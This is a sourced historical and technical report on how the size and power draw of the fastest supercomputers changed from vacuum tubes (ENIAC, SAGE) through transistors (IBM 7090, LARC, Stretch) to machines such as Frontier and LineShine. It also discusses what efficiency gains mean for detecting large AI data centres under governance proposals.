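# The size and power draw of leading supercomputers from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, and what they imply for AI hardware

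## Supercomputers, how they are measured, and the question about AI

A supercomputer is a computer that ranks among the fastest of its day. No fixed speed makes a machine a supercomputer, because ordinary computers keep catching up with old records. TOP500, the standard ranking, does not define the word and, according to its *About* page, ranks any system that can complete its benchmark.

The few fastest machines are called leadership supercomputers. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines a "Leadership System" as one of the most advanced computing systems in the world for solving scientific and engineering problems. The Secretary of Energy must run at least one facility for such systems, and researchers from companies, universities, national laboratories and other agencies compete for time on them. Governments usually buy these machines. In the June list from TOP500 (2026),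 seven of the ten fastest were at public institutions, two belonged to the Italian energy group Eni, and one belonged to Microsoft.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 74 cabinets that weigh four tons each and occupy more than 7,300 square feet of floor, according to the laboratory's *Super construction at super scale*. Builders had to carry that weight down to bedrock, and they put up a separate cooling plant that sends at least 6,000 gallons of water a minute over the roof. The hall's original 15 megawatts of electrical capacity were not enough, so the laboratory ran new power lines through the forest, as Jim Rogers, its director of computing and facilities, recounted in *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?* Frontier's early users simulated a block of iron and platinum atom by atom, modeled damage to the tungsten surfaces of fusion reactors and traced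 variants of the virus behind COVID-19.

A computer works by switching electrical signals, and its substrate is the physical device that does the switching. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes. Later ones used discrete transistors, wired together one by one, and then microchips, which hold many transistors on one piece of silicon. A change of substrate replaces the device itself, which is a bigger change than rearranging devices of the same kind. For example, when Oak Ridge added graphics processors to its ordinary ones in 2012, the substrate stayed the same because both kinds were microchips.

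### The machine for a given job and the largest machine

Computers have shrunk, but leading supercomputers have not. Better hardware shrinks the machine needed for a fixed level of computing performance, almost by definition. The largest machine anyone builds need not shrink, because its buyers can use the better hardware to get more speed instead.

Jaguar, Oak Ridge's computer of 2009 and then the fastest in the world, could perform at most 2.3 million billion arithmetic operations a second, and by Rogers's figures it drew 7 megawatts. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, performed about 3 million billion on 46 kilowatts, according to the efficiency ranking that TOP500 (2026) published in June. KAIROS was therefore faster on about 1/150 of the power, even though the comparison favors Jaguar by using its theoretical maximum speed and KAIROS's benchmark result. KAIROS ranked only 446th in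 the world for speed. The fastest machine on the same list, China's LineShine, drew 42 megawatts, six times as much as Jaguar. Floor space can also grow. Frontier takes up about 1,700 square feet more than its predecessor, Summit, and has ten times the theoretical speed.

### FLOP/s, Linpack and precision

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a string of digits with a movable point, as in scientific notation, and an operation is one addition or multiplication. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is 10^18.

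A manufacturer can calculate a machine's theoretical peak on paper. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an Intel processor that completes 4 operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles a second, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. Real programs fall short of the peak, partly because processors spend time waiting for data. On the June 2026 list, Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, reached 51 percent of its peak, and Germany's JUPITER Booster reached 82 percent.

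Those measured speeds come from Linpack, a benchmark that began in 1979 as an appendix to a software manual, meant to tell users how long their matrix problems would take. The computer has to solve a dense system of linear equations, Ax = b, in which A is a square table of random numbers with n rows and x holds the n unknowns. The prescribed method eliminates one unknown after another, swapping rows to keep rounding errors small, and takes about (2/3)n³ operations. The operator picks n, normally large enough to fill most of the memory, then times the run and divides the number of operations by the number of seconds. Frontier's 2022 run lasted 8,829 seconds at 1.10 exaflops, which implies about 24 million equations. The TOP500 (2026) call for entries forbids algorithms that need fewer operations, because the formula would then count operations the machine never performed.

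The same rules require 64-bit arithmetic, meaning that the computer uses 64 bits, or binary digits, for each number. This precision gives about 16 decimal digits, which scientists want because rounding errors accumulate over a long simulation. AI training can use much lower precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares AI machines at 16 bits. The *Methodology* of the research group Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because the group believes most of the largest training runs now use them.

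Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less traffic to and from memory, so a machine's speed depends on the precision it uses. Frontier reached 6.6 exaflops on a data-comparison program that mixed precisions, six times its Linpack score at the time. An exaflop in an AI company's announcement is therefore a different amount of computing from an exaflop of Linpack, and the ratio between them varies by chip.

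### How the TOP500 list comes about

Hans Meuer of the Mannheim Supercomputer Seminar began publishing yearly counts of the machines installed by each big manufacturer in 1986. These counts came to mean little once a manufacturer's cheapest and most expensive models differed enormously in speed, and the TOP500 list replaced them in 1993, according to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*. A new list appears every June and November. Entry is voluntary. Whoever submits a machine supplies its location, processors, memory and Linpack score, and the compilers check a random sample by contacting the sites. They exclude any system assembled only to win a place, and they warn that errors are "bound to exist".

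Participation in the TOP500 list is voluntary, so a powerful machine may be missing from it. LineShine first appeared in June 2026, in first place (TOP500, 2026). The list gives no power figure for Microsoft's Eagle, which ranks seventh. Pilz and colleagues found voluntary lists too sparse to show trends in AI machines, so they compiled their own dataset.

A high rank shows little more than that a machine solves dense systems of equations quickly. The list's compilers say that no realistic application runs closer to a machine's peak speed than Linpack does. On HPCG, a benchmark limited mostly by memory speed, the American machine El Capitan reached 17.4 petaflops, less than 1 percent of its Linpack score of 1,809 petaflops. Linpack is still useful for a historical record because almost any computer can run it. In its first twenty years, the list covered machines whose speeds spanned twelve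 orders of magnitude.

### The power of the computer and the power of the site

The list's power column covers the computer but not the building around it, so it excludes the chillers and cooling towers outside. *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, from a working group of supercomputing centers called EE HPC WG, requires each figure to include the processors and the network that joins them. Its stricter levels also require storage and any fans or pumps inside the cabinets.

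Few operators meter the whole machine. At the lowest of the three quality levels, they may measure a group of processors that draws just 40 kilowatts, which is 1/500 of the power of a 20-megawatt machine, and scale the result up. *Status of L1/L2/L3 Submissions* (Bates, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 182 of the 500 power figures on that year's June list were measured, 14 of them at the highest level. Timing also matters, because the unsolved part of the matrix shrinks during a Linpack run and power draw falls as a result. A study by Scogland and colleagues, described in EE HPC WG's *HPC System Power & Energy Measurement Methodology for Benchmarking*, found that the rules of the time allowed variations of up to 20 percent from timing and another 10 to 15 percent from samples that were too small. Small differences between two listed machines therefore mean little, but errors of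 this size could not produce the 150-fold gap between Jaguar and KAIROS.

Even for a single computer the answer depends on what one counts, as Frontier's figures show.

| Frontier's power | Megawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, ready for work | 6.9 | Rogers |
| Average demand in service | 18 | Rogers |
| Average over the 2022 Linpack run | 20.6 | Rogers |
| Peak during that run | 24.1 | Rogers |
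| Figure on the June 2026 list | 24.6 | TOP500 |
| Peak demand | 29 | Rogers |

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computers. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no power went to cooling or electrical losses. Rogers gave a PUE of 1.4 for Jaguar and about 1.03 for Frontier, which runs on warmer water and needs no chillers. If the 7 and 29 megawatts in the same talk are the draw of the computers alone, the sites would have needed about 10 and 30 megawatts. From Jaguar to Frontier, the computer's power would then have grown about fourfold and the site's about threefold. AI data centers have higher PUEs than Frontier. At peak load, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Top-system power, the draw of the fastest machine in a given year, excludes cooling unless otherwise stated.

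### Power, performance and efficiency

Energy efficiency is computing performance per watt. An identity follows directly from that definition:

power = performance / energy efficiency

Dividing El Capitan's performance of 1,809 petaflops by its efficiency of 60.94 billion FLOP/s per watt gives a power draw of 29.7 megawatts, which matches the figure on the list. This calculation works only if performance and efficiency refer to the same numerical precision and both cover either the computer alone or the whole site.

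Dividing one year's identity by that of the year before gives the same rule for growth:

yearly growth factor of power = growth factor of performance / growth factor of efficiency

Suppose a laboratory owns a 100-petaflop computer with an efficiency of 10 billion FLOP/s per watt, so it draws 10 megawatts. A year later the laboratory buys a successor that is twice as fast and 1.25 times as efficient. Power grows by a factor of 2/1.25, or 1.6, to 16 megawatts. If the successor had been only 1.25 times as fast, power would have stayed at 10 megawatts. Now suppose a new substrate makes the original machine ten times as efficient. The laboratory could then run 100 petaflops on 1 megawatt, 1,000 petaflops on 10 megawatts, or, if it found the money for a larger machine, 10,000 petaflops on 100 megawatts.

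A laboratory can use a gain in efficiency to do more computing or to use less energy, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which it will choose. Efficiency is a property of the hardware, but people decide how much performance to buy, within the limits of a budget and a building. They may want more computing when each unit takes less energy. Using the gain to do more computing is called rebound. Pilz and colleagues found it in AI supercomputers, which they define as clusters of AI chips on one campus that can train large models. Between 2019 and 2025, the efficiency of the leading ones grew by a factor of 1.34 a year and their performance by a factor of 2.5. Because power is performance divided by efficiency, these figures imply that power grew by a factor of almost 1.9 a year. Pilz and colleagues separately estimated the factor at 2.0.

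### Would the largest AI sites shrink?

If a new substrate made AI computing far more efficient, would the largest AI sites shrink, or would their owners fill them with more computing? Past changes of hardware are the obvious evidence, but governments bought most of the machines in that record, while private companies own the largest AI clusters.

The answer matters to governments that hope to oversee AI. Advanced training takes many chips, which are easy to detect and count in large numbers, so *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats them as a convenient point of control. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors would look for large data centers and their transmission lines in satellite images. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judged that sites above about 10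 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, are still mostly detectable. A 1-megawatt site has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single public analysis of satellite images and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Work on oversight also tends to start from today's chips. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) leaves out optical, quantum and neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computers, an omission it acknowledges.

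If developers spent every efficiency gain on more computing, their leading sites would stay conspicuous. A fixed capability would still become easier to hide, which matters if that capability is dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts and the improvement in chip efficiency at about 1.6 times a year. At that pace, the same computing would fit under the 10-megawatt threshold in about five and a half years without a new substrate. A substrate ten times as efficient would cut the draw to 13 megawatts in one step.

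## The size of vacuum-tube computers: ENIAC and SAGE

A vacuum tube, the switch in the first electronic computers, is a sealed glass bulb with the air pumped out. Inside, an electric filament heats a metal surface, the cathode, until electrons escape from it. A positively charged plate attracts them across the gap, creating a current. Between the cathode and the plate is a grid of fine wire. A small negative voltage on the grid repels the electrons and cuts off the current, and removing it lets the current flow again. The plate's voltage changes as the current starts and stops, and this change can control the grid of the next tube. Two tubes can store a binary digit if they are wired so that whichever one is conducting keeps the other off.

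The filament has to stay hot because a cold cathode releases almost no electrons, so a tube draws power even when idle. *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (Weik, 1955) collected figures on 84 American machines for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. It found that the forty machines with usable data averaged 110 tubes per kilowatt, or about 9 watts per tube, including losses in transformers and the surrounding circuits. Nearly all of that power turned into heat, which fans or air conditioners had to remove. Tubes were also bulky, and each needed wiring, resistors and airflow.

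The filaments in vacuum tubes burn out, much as they do in light bulbs. If a tube lasts L hours on average, a machine with N tubes loses one about every L/N hours. ENIAC had 17,468 tubes and ran for an average of 5.6 hours between errors. Even if a dead tube had caused every error, the average tube would have lasted 17,468 × 5.6 hours, or about 11 years. Tubes that reliable would still stop a machine of ENIAC's size several times a day.

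### ENIAC

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, to calculate firing tables for the Army's guns. It passed its acceptance test in 1946. According to Weik's entry, ENIAC filled 42 cabinets and took up 1,800 square feet of floor. It could do 5,000 additions a second, each taking 200 microseconds. The entry doesn't list its weight. The usual figure of more than 30 short tons appears in a blog, A Medley of Potpourri (2019), and is less certain than the other figures.

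Some of ENIAC's bulk came from its design. It worked in decimal digits and used tubes for its fast memory, which held twenty ten-digit numbers. The same university's next computer, EDVAC, worked in binary and stored its numbers as sound pulses traveling through mercury. EDVAC had only 3,563 tubes, took up 490 square feet and drew 50 kilowatts, although it took about four times as long as ENIAC to add two numbers.

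Published figures for ENIAC's power range from 150 to 200 kilowatts. Weik's figure, 174 kilowatts, has the advantage of coming from the laboratory that operated the machine. It covers the computer but not air conditioning, so it probably excludes the fans that blew outside air through ENIAC. For EDVAC, air conditioning added 25 kilowatts to the computer's 50. The blog's figure of 150 kilowatts comes with no explanation of what it includes. The figures may differ partly because ENIAC changed considerably over its life, and Weik described it as it stood in 1955, by which time it also had a magnetic memory. Weik also warned that each entry in the survey probably contained at least one error. Using either end of the published range instead of 174 kilowatts would change the machine's calculated efficiency by only about 15 percent.

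### A SAGE direction center

The largest vacuum-tube computers were the AN/FSQ-7s, built for SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a US Air Force network for defending North America against Soviet bombers. MITRE, an engineering organization that worked on SAGE, describes the AN/FSQ-7 as the largest computer ever built. These machines controlled weapons in real time and were not general-purpose scientific supercomputers, but this report includes them because of their size.

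Each direction center defended one sector of the country. Radars sent it data over telephone lines. Its computer combined the data with flight plans, tracked every aircraft, and guided interceptors and missiles. The first center began operating in 1958 at McGuire Air Force Base, according to the Computer History Museum's *Plan for SAGE Direction Center*. IBM, which made the computers, had produced 25 pairs by 1961.

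A typical SAGE center was a windowless concrete building four stories high and 150 feet square. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959) describes it as shock-resistant and "contamination proof", with a separate building, 110 feet square, for power and air conditioning. On the fourth floor, more than a hundred officers and airmen sat at display consoles, according to *Sage*, by Everett, Zraket and Bennington. Two identical computers took up the second floor, one on each side, with shared equipment between them. One ran the air defense while technicians tested or repaired the other. The active computer copied changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute, so the standby could take over within seconds.

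Ballistic Research Laboratories' *Computing System Descriptions* (1961) gives IBM's figures of 22,500 square feet and 275 tons for the pair of SAGE computers. MITRE gives 7,500 square feet for each machine, which would leave a third of the floor for shared equipment and maintenance. The active computer executed about 75,000 instructions a second.

Sources disagree about how many tubes a SAGE center had. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), the record of a public lecture, gives over 49,000 for a center, and IBM estimated 50,000 for a pair of computers. Everett and colleagues counted almost 60,000, but their wording could mean one computer or two, while MITRE assigns 60,000 to each machine. MITRE's figure is probably a misreading, because O'Reilly's *Basic circuitry*, a chapter of Bernd Ulmann's book on the AN/FSQ-7, puts a single machine at fewer than 30,000.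 According to IBM's manual, more than half of an installation's tubes were processing air-defense data at any given time, which also suggests that the total covered an active computer, an idle twin and some shared equipment. A center therefore had 50,000 to 60,000 tubes. The remaining gap may come from differences in what people counted or between sites, since IBM kept improving the equipment as it built new centers.

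The power figures differ because they cover different parts of a center. A whole center needed about 3 megawatts, which the fastest scientific computers did not reach until around 2000. O'Reilly's *Power supply*, another chapter of Ulmann's book, assigns 1 megawatt to the two computers and their associated equipment and 2 megawatts to lighting and air conditioning. IBM's figure for the two computers was 750 kilowatts. One installation's figures do not fit this breakdown. The System Development Corporation, which helped write SAGE's programs, reported 1,500 kilowatts for the computer at its California site and another 288 for air conditioning. Its entry does not state whether it had one machine or two.

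SAGE's engineers made tubes much less troublesome than they had been in ENIAC. Technicians varied the supply voltage to a group of circuits while a test program ran. A circuit with a worn part failed after a smaller voltage change than a healthy circuit did, so technicians could replace the part before it failed in service. The tubes sat in plug-in units of six or nine, which made replacement quick. In early 1960 the California installation averaged 13 hours between errors and did useful work for 97 percent of the time its operators tried to run it, compared with 69 percent for ENIAC in 1955.

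### Operations per second per watt

Dividing speed by power gives a rough efficiency for both machines.

| Machine and what the power covers | Operations per second | Kilowatts | Operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, computer only | 5,000 | 174 | 0.029 |
| SAGE, two computers (IBM's figure) | 75,000 | 750 | 0.10 |
| SAGE, two computers and associated equipment | 75,000 | 1,000 | 0.075 |
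| SAGE, whole site | 75,000 | 3,000 | 0.025 |

SAGE's computers come out about three times as efficient as ENIAC, even though half of them were on standby. Counting only the active machine, at half of IBM's figure, would raise the ratio to seven. Counting the whole site would make SAGE look slightly less efficient than ENIAC, but that comparison would be unfair because ENIAC's figure leaves out its cooling and building.

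The two figures also count different operations. ENIAC's is its top speed for adding ten-digit decimal numbers, excluding the time needed to fetch them from storage. SAGE's is an average over the mix of instructions in a working program, including memory access. Many of those instructions handled two 16-bit numbers at once, because the machine stored an aircraft's position as a pair of coordinates. The choice of operation matters even more, since by the survey's timings SAGE was about 17 times as fast as ENIAC at addition and 170 times as fast at multiplication. With IBM's power figure, SAGE would be about four times as efficient as ENIAC at addition and almost 40 times as efficient at multiplication. Neither machine had built-in floating-point arithmetic, so these numbers are not FLOP/s per watt, and only their order of magnitude can be compared with modern figures such as El Capitan's tens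 of billions of FLOP/s per watt.

### How much of SAGE's size came from its tubes

A computer is facility-scale when its owner has to design a building, a power supply and a cooling plant around it. Most tube computers were not facility-scale. In Weik's table of power requirements, only three machines drew more than 100 kilowatts, and the smallest drew about 1 kilowatt. The ELECOM-50, a business computer, had 160 tubes, drew 2 kilowatts and covered 20 square feet. Tubes made each unit of computing large and hot, but the size of a machine also depended on how much computing its buyer wanted.

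SAGE was a facility-scale system, but one working computer accounted for only a small part of the facility's space and power. The four floors of 22,500 square feet each total 90,000 square feet, and MITRE's figure of 7,500 for one computer is a twelfth of that. The display system needed 35,000 square feet, more than both computers and their shared equipment. The rest went to offices, maintenance and other support. One computer used between an eighth and a sixth of the 3 megawatts, not counting cooling.

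Cooling is the most uncertain part of this calculation, because it is unclear how much of the 2 megawatts for lighting and air conditioning was used to cool the tubes. The California installation used about 0.2 kilowatts of air conditioning for each kilowatt of computing. At that rate, cooling 1 megawatt of computers and displays would take 200 kilowatts, and the other 1.8 megawatts would have gone to the building and its staff. The 3 megawatts may also have been the capacity of the supply, with the usual demand lower.

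The second computer, kept on standby, doubled the number of machines without adding speed. Unreliable tubes were one reason for having it, but probably not the main one. The U.S. Air Force's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7* (1966) lists the standby computer among measures to make air defense less vulnerable, along with alternate communications and shock-resistant buildings. A network that has to run around the clock also needs a spare for maintenance, whatever its computers are made of. IBM also offered a paired version of the AN/FSQ-31, a transistor computer it was building for the Air Force's bomber command.

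The AN/FSQ-31 gives some idea of SAGE without tubes. It could add in 2.5 microseconds, compared with 12 for the AN/FSQ-7, and its basic version drew 109 kilowatts. Two of them would have needed about 220 kilowatts instead of 750. The computer itself covered 740 square feet, about half the area of the equipment at the California installation. Transistors could therefore have removed most of the computers' power demand and freed much of the second floor, but SAGE would still have needed its consoles, operators and protected building. Because the AN/FSQ-31 had a different design and job from the AN/FSQ-7, it shows the effect of replacing tubes less directly than IBM's 709, a tube computer that the company rebuilt with transistors.

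SAGE's computing equipment filled a whole floor of each center because it used vacuum tubes, but the decision to build more than twenty centers was a response to the Cold War military threat. In the Computer Museum History Center lecture, the historian Paul Edwards traced SAGE back to Whirlwind, a computer that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began as the controller for a flight simulator. Whirlwind cost about $5 million, at least ten times as much as most computer projects at the time. Its Navy sponsor was losing interest, and there was a proposal to cut its budget by about 90 percent. Then the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force came under public pressure to defend American cities, and Whirlwind was repurposed to process radar data. SAGE eventually cost $8 billion in 1964 dollars.

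Floor area is also a poor way to compare the size of machines built from different hardware. One AN/FSQ-7 covered 7,500 square feet, about as much as Frontier, but drew no more than a fiftieth of the power. ENIAC drew 174 kilowatts over 1,800 square feet, or about 100 watts per square foot. Frontier draws more than 3,000 watts per square foot, based on the power figure in the June 2026 list. Tube computers needed large buildings mainly because their parts were bulky, whereas Frontier needs one because of its weight, electricity supply and water cooling.

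## From tubes to transistors: the same computer with less power

IBM built nearly the same scientific computer twice, first with vacuum tubes as the 709 and then with transistors as the 7090. Both handled numbers 36 bits at a time, and the 7090 could run programs written for the 709. Few other pairs of machines show the effect of replacing tubes with transistors while so little else changed.

The match is imperfect because IBM made other improvements. The 7090 had up to eight input and output channels instead of six, a new unit for routing data, and faster core memory, which stored bits in tiny magnetic rings. An addition on the 7090 took exactly two memory cycles, so some of its extra speed came from the memory.

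### IBM's claims and the owners' figures

IBM stated in its sales bulletin *7090 Data Processing System* (1959) that transistors cut power and air-conditioning needs by as much as 70 percent, and that cabinets that could stand side by side saved up to half the floor space. The average time listed in the bulletin for adding whole numbers fell from 24 to 4.8 microseconds, a factor of 5, and for division from 240 to 33.6, a factor of 7. Floating-point multiplication, which matters more to scientists, became 6.4 times as fast.

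Six times the speed on 30 percent of the power gives 6/0.3, or 20 times the performance per watt. The smallest and largest speedups in the bulletin would give 17 and 24 times. The European physics laboratory CERN replaced its 709 with a 7090 in 1963, and CERN's *Just add "0"* describes the new machine as about four times as powerful, which would reduce the gain to 13 times. CERN's estimate may be lower because whole programs also spend time waiting for tapes and printers.

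Owners' reports can be used to check the advertised power saving. Twelve entries in Ballistic Research Laboratories' *IBM 709* (1961), part of the Army's survey of American computers, give usable figures in kilowatts. They range from 70 at a Navy test station to 212 at the System Development Corporation, with a median of 108. The figures vary partly because owners attached different equipment to the computer. The System Development Corporation, for example, had 20 tape units.

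The 7090 entries from Ballistic Research Laboratories are fewer and disagree more. IBM put the computer's power at 5.8 kilowatts, and two owners, General Electric and Westinghouse, gave almost the same number. That figure probably covers only part of the system, since it is 95 percent below the median for the 709, a far larger saving than IBM advertised. Union Carbide reported 300 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), nearly nine times what two other owners reported. Kilovolt-amperes measure voltage times current, and a computer's real power in kilowatts is usually somewhat lower.

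The best comparison comes from the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons. It had a 709 and a 7090, each with the same amount of core memory and ten tape units, and used both to solve differential equations. The 709 drew 134 kilowatts and the 7090 drew 28, or 79 percent less. (The 709 entry lists 192 kilowatts and 134 kVA, but the units must be swapped, because 192 times the stated power factor of 0.70 is 134.) Space Technology Laboratories, a California engineering company, also had both models and reported a drop from 160 to 35 kVA, or 78 percent.

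With Livermore's power figures and a sixfold gain in speed, performance per watt rose by a factor of 29. The plausible range is therefore about 13 to 30, and IBM's figures give a reasonable middle value of 20.

Floor space fell by much less than the 50 percent IBM claimed. Space Technology Laboratories reported 2,000 square feet for a 709 and 1,700 for its 7090. At Livermore, both machines had 25-by-40-foot rooms and cooling plants of the same size. Tape units, printers and space for operators probably took up much of the room with either machine.

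### Why a transistor needs less power and space

A transistor switches current inside a solid crystal, usually germanium in the computers of this period. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to the crystal, and these impurities supply mobile electric charges at room temperature. A common type has three layers, and a small current into the thin middle layer, the base, lets a much larger current flow between the outer two. Cutting off the base current stops the flow.

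A transistor needs no heated filament because the charges in a semiconductor are already free to move. It also works at a few volts, while a tube typically needs a hundred or more to pull electrons across a vacuum. Power is voltage times current, so the same current uses less power at a lower voltage.

A transistor needs no glass bulb, and its working part is a speck of crystal. Each one gives off little heat, so designers can pack them closely without overheating them. Close packing also shortens the wires between them, so signals take less time to travel.

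Dividing a whole machine's power by its number of switches gives a rough idea of how much power transistors saved. The IBM 701, an earlier tube computer, had 4,000 tubes, and two owners quoted in Ballistic Research Laboratories' *IBM 701* (1961) reported power draws of 65 and 80 kilowatts. That is 16 to 20 watts per tube, about twice the average for tube computers. IBM's Stretch, a transistor supercomputer, needed about 100 kilowatts for some 200,000 transistors, or half a watt each. These per-switch figures include the power used by memory, tapes and printers, so they overstate what a single tube or transistor used.

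Power use fell less per machine than per switch, partly because designers used more switches. The 7090's arithmetic unit had 20,000 transistors, while the 709's had 2,000 tubes and 14,500 diodes, which are simpler parts that pass current in one direction.

Reliability also improved. General Electric's 7090 averaged 110 hours between errors in the summer of 1960. Owners of the 701 had reported averages between 1.5 and 8 hours.

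Buyers could now get the same capability from a much smaller computer. The 1604-A, a transistor computer for scientific work and real-time control, fit in a 20-by-20-foot room and needed 5.9 kilowatts, according to a brochure from its maker, Control Data. In its next survey, Ballistic Research Laboratories (1964) listed the DDP-24, an $87,000 machine that drew 0.4 kilowatts and covered 15 square feet. It added two numbers in 10 microseconds, slightly less time than a SAGE computer took.

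### What the largest buyers did with the gain

Livermore and the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, both run by the University of California for the Atomic Energy Commission, bought the first transistor supercomputers. Livermore's was LARC, built by the Univac division of Sperry Rand and installed in 1960. In 1961 Los Alamos received Stretch from IBM, which called it the *Most Powerful Computer in the World* in a press release of that title (1961).

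The table compares the two with Livermore's 709 and 7090. It uses entries from the Army survey, including Ballistic Research Laboratories' *UNIVAC LARC* (1961), and the manufacturers' prices for typical systems. Stretch's price comes from a 1960 description reproduced by the IT History Society.

| Machine | Computer, kilowatts | Cooling, kilowatts | Computer room, square feet | Price, millions of dollars |
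|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 709 (tubes) | 134 | 22 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| IBM 7090 (transistors) | 28 | 22 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| LARC (transistors) | 167 | 56 | 3,720 | 6 |
| Stretch (transistors) | 100 | 75 | 2,500 | More than 10 |

LARC's cooling figure is the rated power of its compressor and pump motors, 75 horsepower in all. Stretch's figures are less certain than the others because they describe an "average" system and, according to its survey entry, the design was still incomplete.

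LARC still needed a facility of its own. It weighed 115,000 pounds and stood in a concrete-block building with its own electrical substation. One large room held the computer and another held its magnetic drums. Livermore kept a spare generator set and a spare cooling unit for it, and needed at least 18 maintenance engineers to run it around the clock.

According to the survey's timings, LARC did floating-point addition and multiplication about 20 times as fast as a 709, and it drew 25 percent more power than Livermore's 709. It was only three to four times as fast as a 7090 but drew six times the power. LARC and the 7090 were both transistor machines of about the same date, yet they differed considerably in efficiency.

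In a planning paper, IBM set a target for Stretch of about 100 times the speed of the 704, the 709's predecessor. The finished machine added in 1.5 microseconds and multiplied in 2.7, about 60 times as fast as a 709 and 10 times as fast as a 7090. These ratios compare single operations, and whole programs probably gained less.

Stretch's large increase in performance came more from overlapping its operations than from its faster transistor circuits, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1961). The machine worked like an assembly line. One unit fetched instructions and prepared them up to ten steps ahead, and another held them with their data, so the arithmetic unit could work almost without pause. Several memory units operated at the same time to keep up.

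This overlapping required many switches, and a machine so large would have been impractical with tubes. At 9 watts per tube, the average for tube computers, 200,000 tubes would have drawn 1.8 megawatts, and at ENIAC's failure rate, one would have failed about every half hour. Transistors let Los Alamos have a far more complex computer that drew about as much power as an ordinary 709.

### Did the leading machine draw more power?

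The first change of substrate, from vacuum tubes to transistors, did not increase the leading machine's power draw. Stretch drew about 100 kilowatts, less than ENIAC's 174 and slightly less than the median 709. LARC drew more than most 709s but less than the two largest in the survey.

Whether top-system power rose or fell depends somewhat on the starting point. Stretch and LARC drew more than the 701, and the power draw of Livermore's top machine rose from 134 to 167 kilowatts when LARC arrived. Measured from SAGE's paired computers, which drew 750 kilowatts, power fell steeply. None of these starting points gives an increase close to the twentyfold gain in efficiency. Top-system power stayed at roughly 100 to 200 kilowatts, and the laboratories used nearly all of the gain to increase speed.

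With cooling, LARC needed about 220 kilowatts and Stretch 175, about 7 and 6 percent of the 3 megawatts that a SAGE center used. Much of SAGE's electricity went to a building full of operators, but even one of its two computers drew more than twice as much as LARC. LARC and Stretch each took up at most half the floor space of a SAGE computer.

Control Data's 6600 and 7600 succeeded Stretch as the fastest computers of the 1960s, and they too used individual transistors. The Computer History Museum's catalog entry *Some facts about the Control Data 6600* describes a photograph of copper tubing that cooled the components and memory. The piped cooling suggests that the 6600's designers packed its circuits tightly, but it doesn't show how much power the whole machine drew. Without comparable power figures for the 6600 and 7600, the finding about the power draw of top systems rests on LARC and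 Stretch.

LARC's substation could probably have powered a larger computer, since it had a 750-kVA transformer and LARC needed only 334 kVA. Money is more likely to have limited LARC's size, because the 7090 cost about five times as much as the 709 per kilowatt of power draw. Stretch cost almost four times as much as a 709 and drew about the same power.

Better hardware also went into many computers besides the fastest one. Ballistic Research Laboratories' *Analysis and Trends* (1961) puts American spending on computing equipment at $10 million a year in 1953, $100 million in 1956 and more than $1 billion by 1961. The survey lists a 709, a 7090 and LARC at Livermore. Together they would have drawn about 330 kilowatts, almost twice as much as LARC alone. Total electricity use by computers could therefore have risen quickly while the power draw of the top systems stayed level.

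## The power drawn by the fastest machine, from the Cray-1 to LineShine

The fastest scientific computer drew about as much power in 1985 as in 1946. ENIAC drew 174 kilowatts, Stretch about 100, the Cray-1 of 1976 115, and the Cray-2 of 1985 about 200. The Cray-1 replaced individual transistors with microchips containing a few logic gates each. Like the earlier move from vacuum tubes to transistors, this change left the power draw of the top system roughly the same. The large increase came later, and LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, draws 42.2 megawatts, 367 times as much as the Cray-1.

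LineShine runs Linpack at 2.198 exaflops without accelerators, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It ranked first in June 2026 and again in November with the same score, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

The table gives one speed and the matching power draw for each leader. The year shown is the year of those figures, because several machines were expanded while they held first place. Speeds are Linpack results, except for the two Crays, for which the table gives theoretical peaks. "List" means the TOP500 power figure, which excludes cooling.

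| Year | Machine | Speed | Megawatts | What the power covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Cray-1 | 160 megaflops | 0.115 | Computer and its power supplies |
| 1985 | Cray-2 | 1.9 gigaflops | About 0.2 | Computer only |
| 1993–96 | Five leaders, CM-5 to CP-PACS | 60–368 gigaflops | – | No comparable figures |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.3 teraflops | 0.85 | Computer, no air conditioning |
| 2001 | ASCI White | 7.2 teraflops | 2–3 | Computer; up to 6 with cooling |
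| 2002 | Earth Simulator | 35.9 teraflops | 3.2 | List, added later |
| 2007 | BlueGene/L | 478 teraflops | 2.3 | List |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 petaflops | 2.3 | List |
| 2009 | Jaguar | 1.76 petaflops | 7.0 | List |
| 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 2.57 petaflops | 4.0 | List |
| 2011 | K computer | 10.5 petaflops | 12.7 | List |
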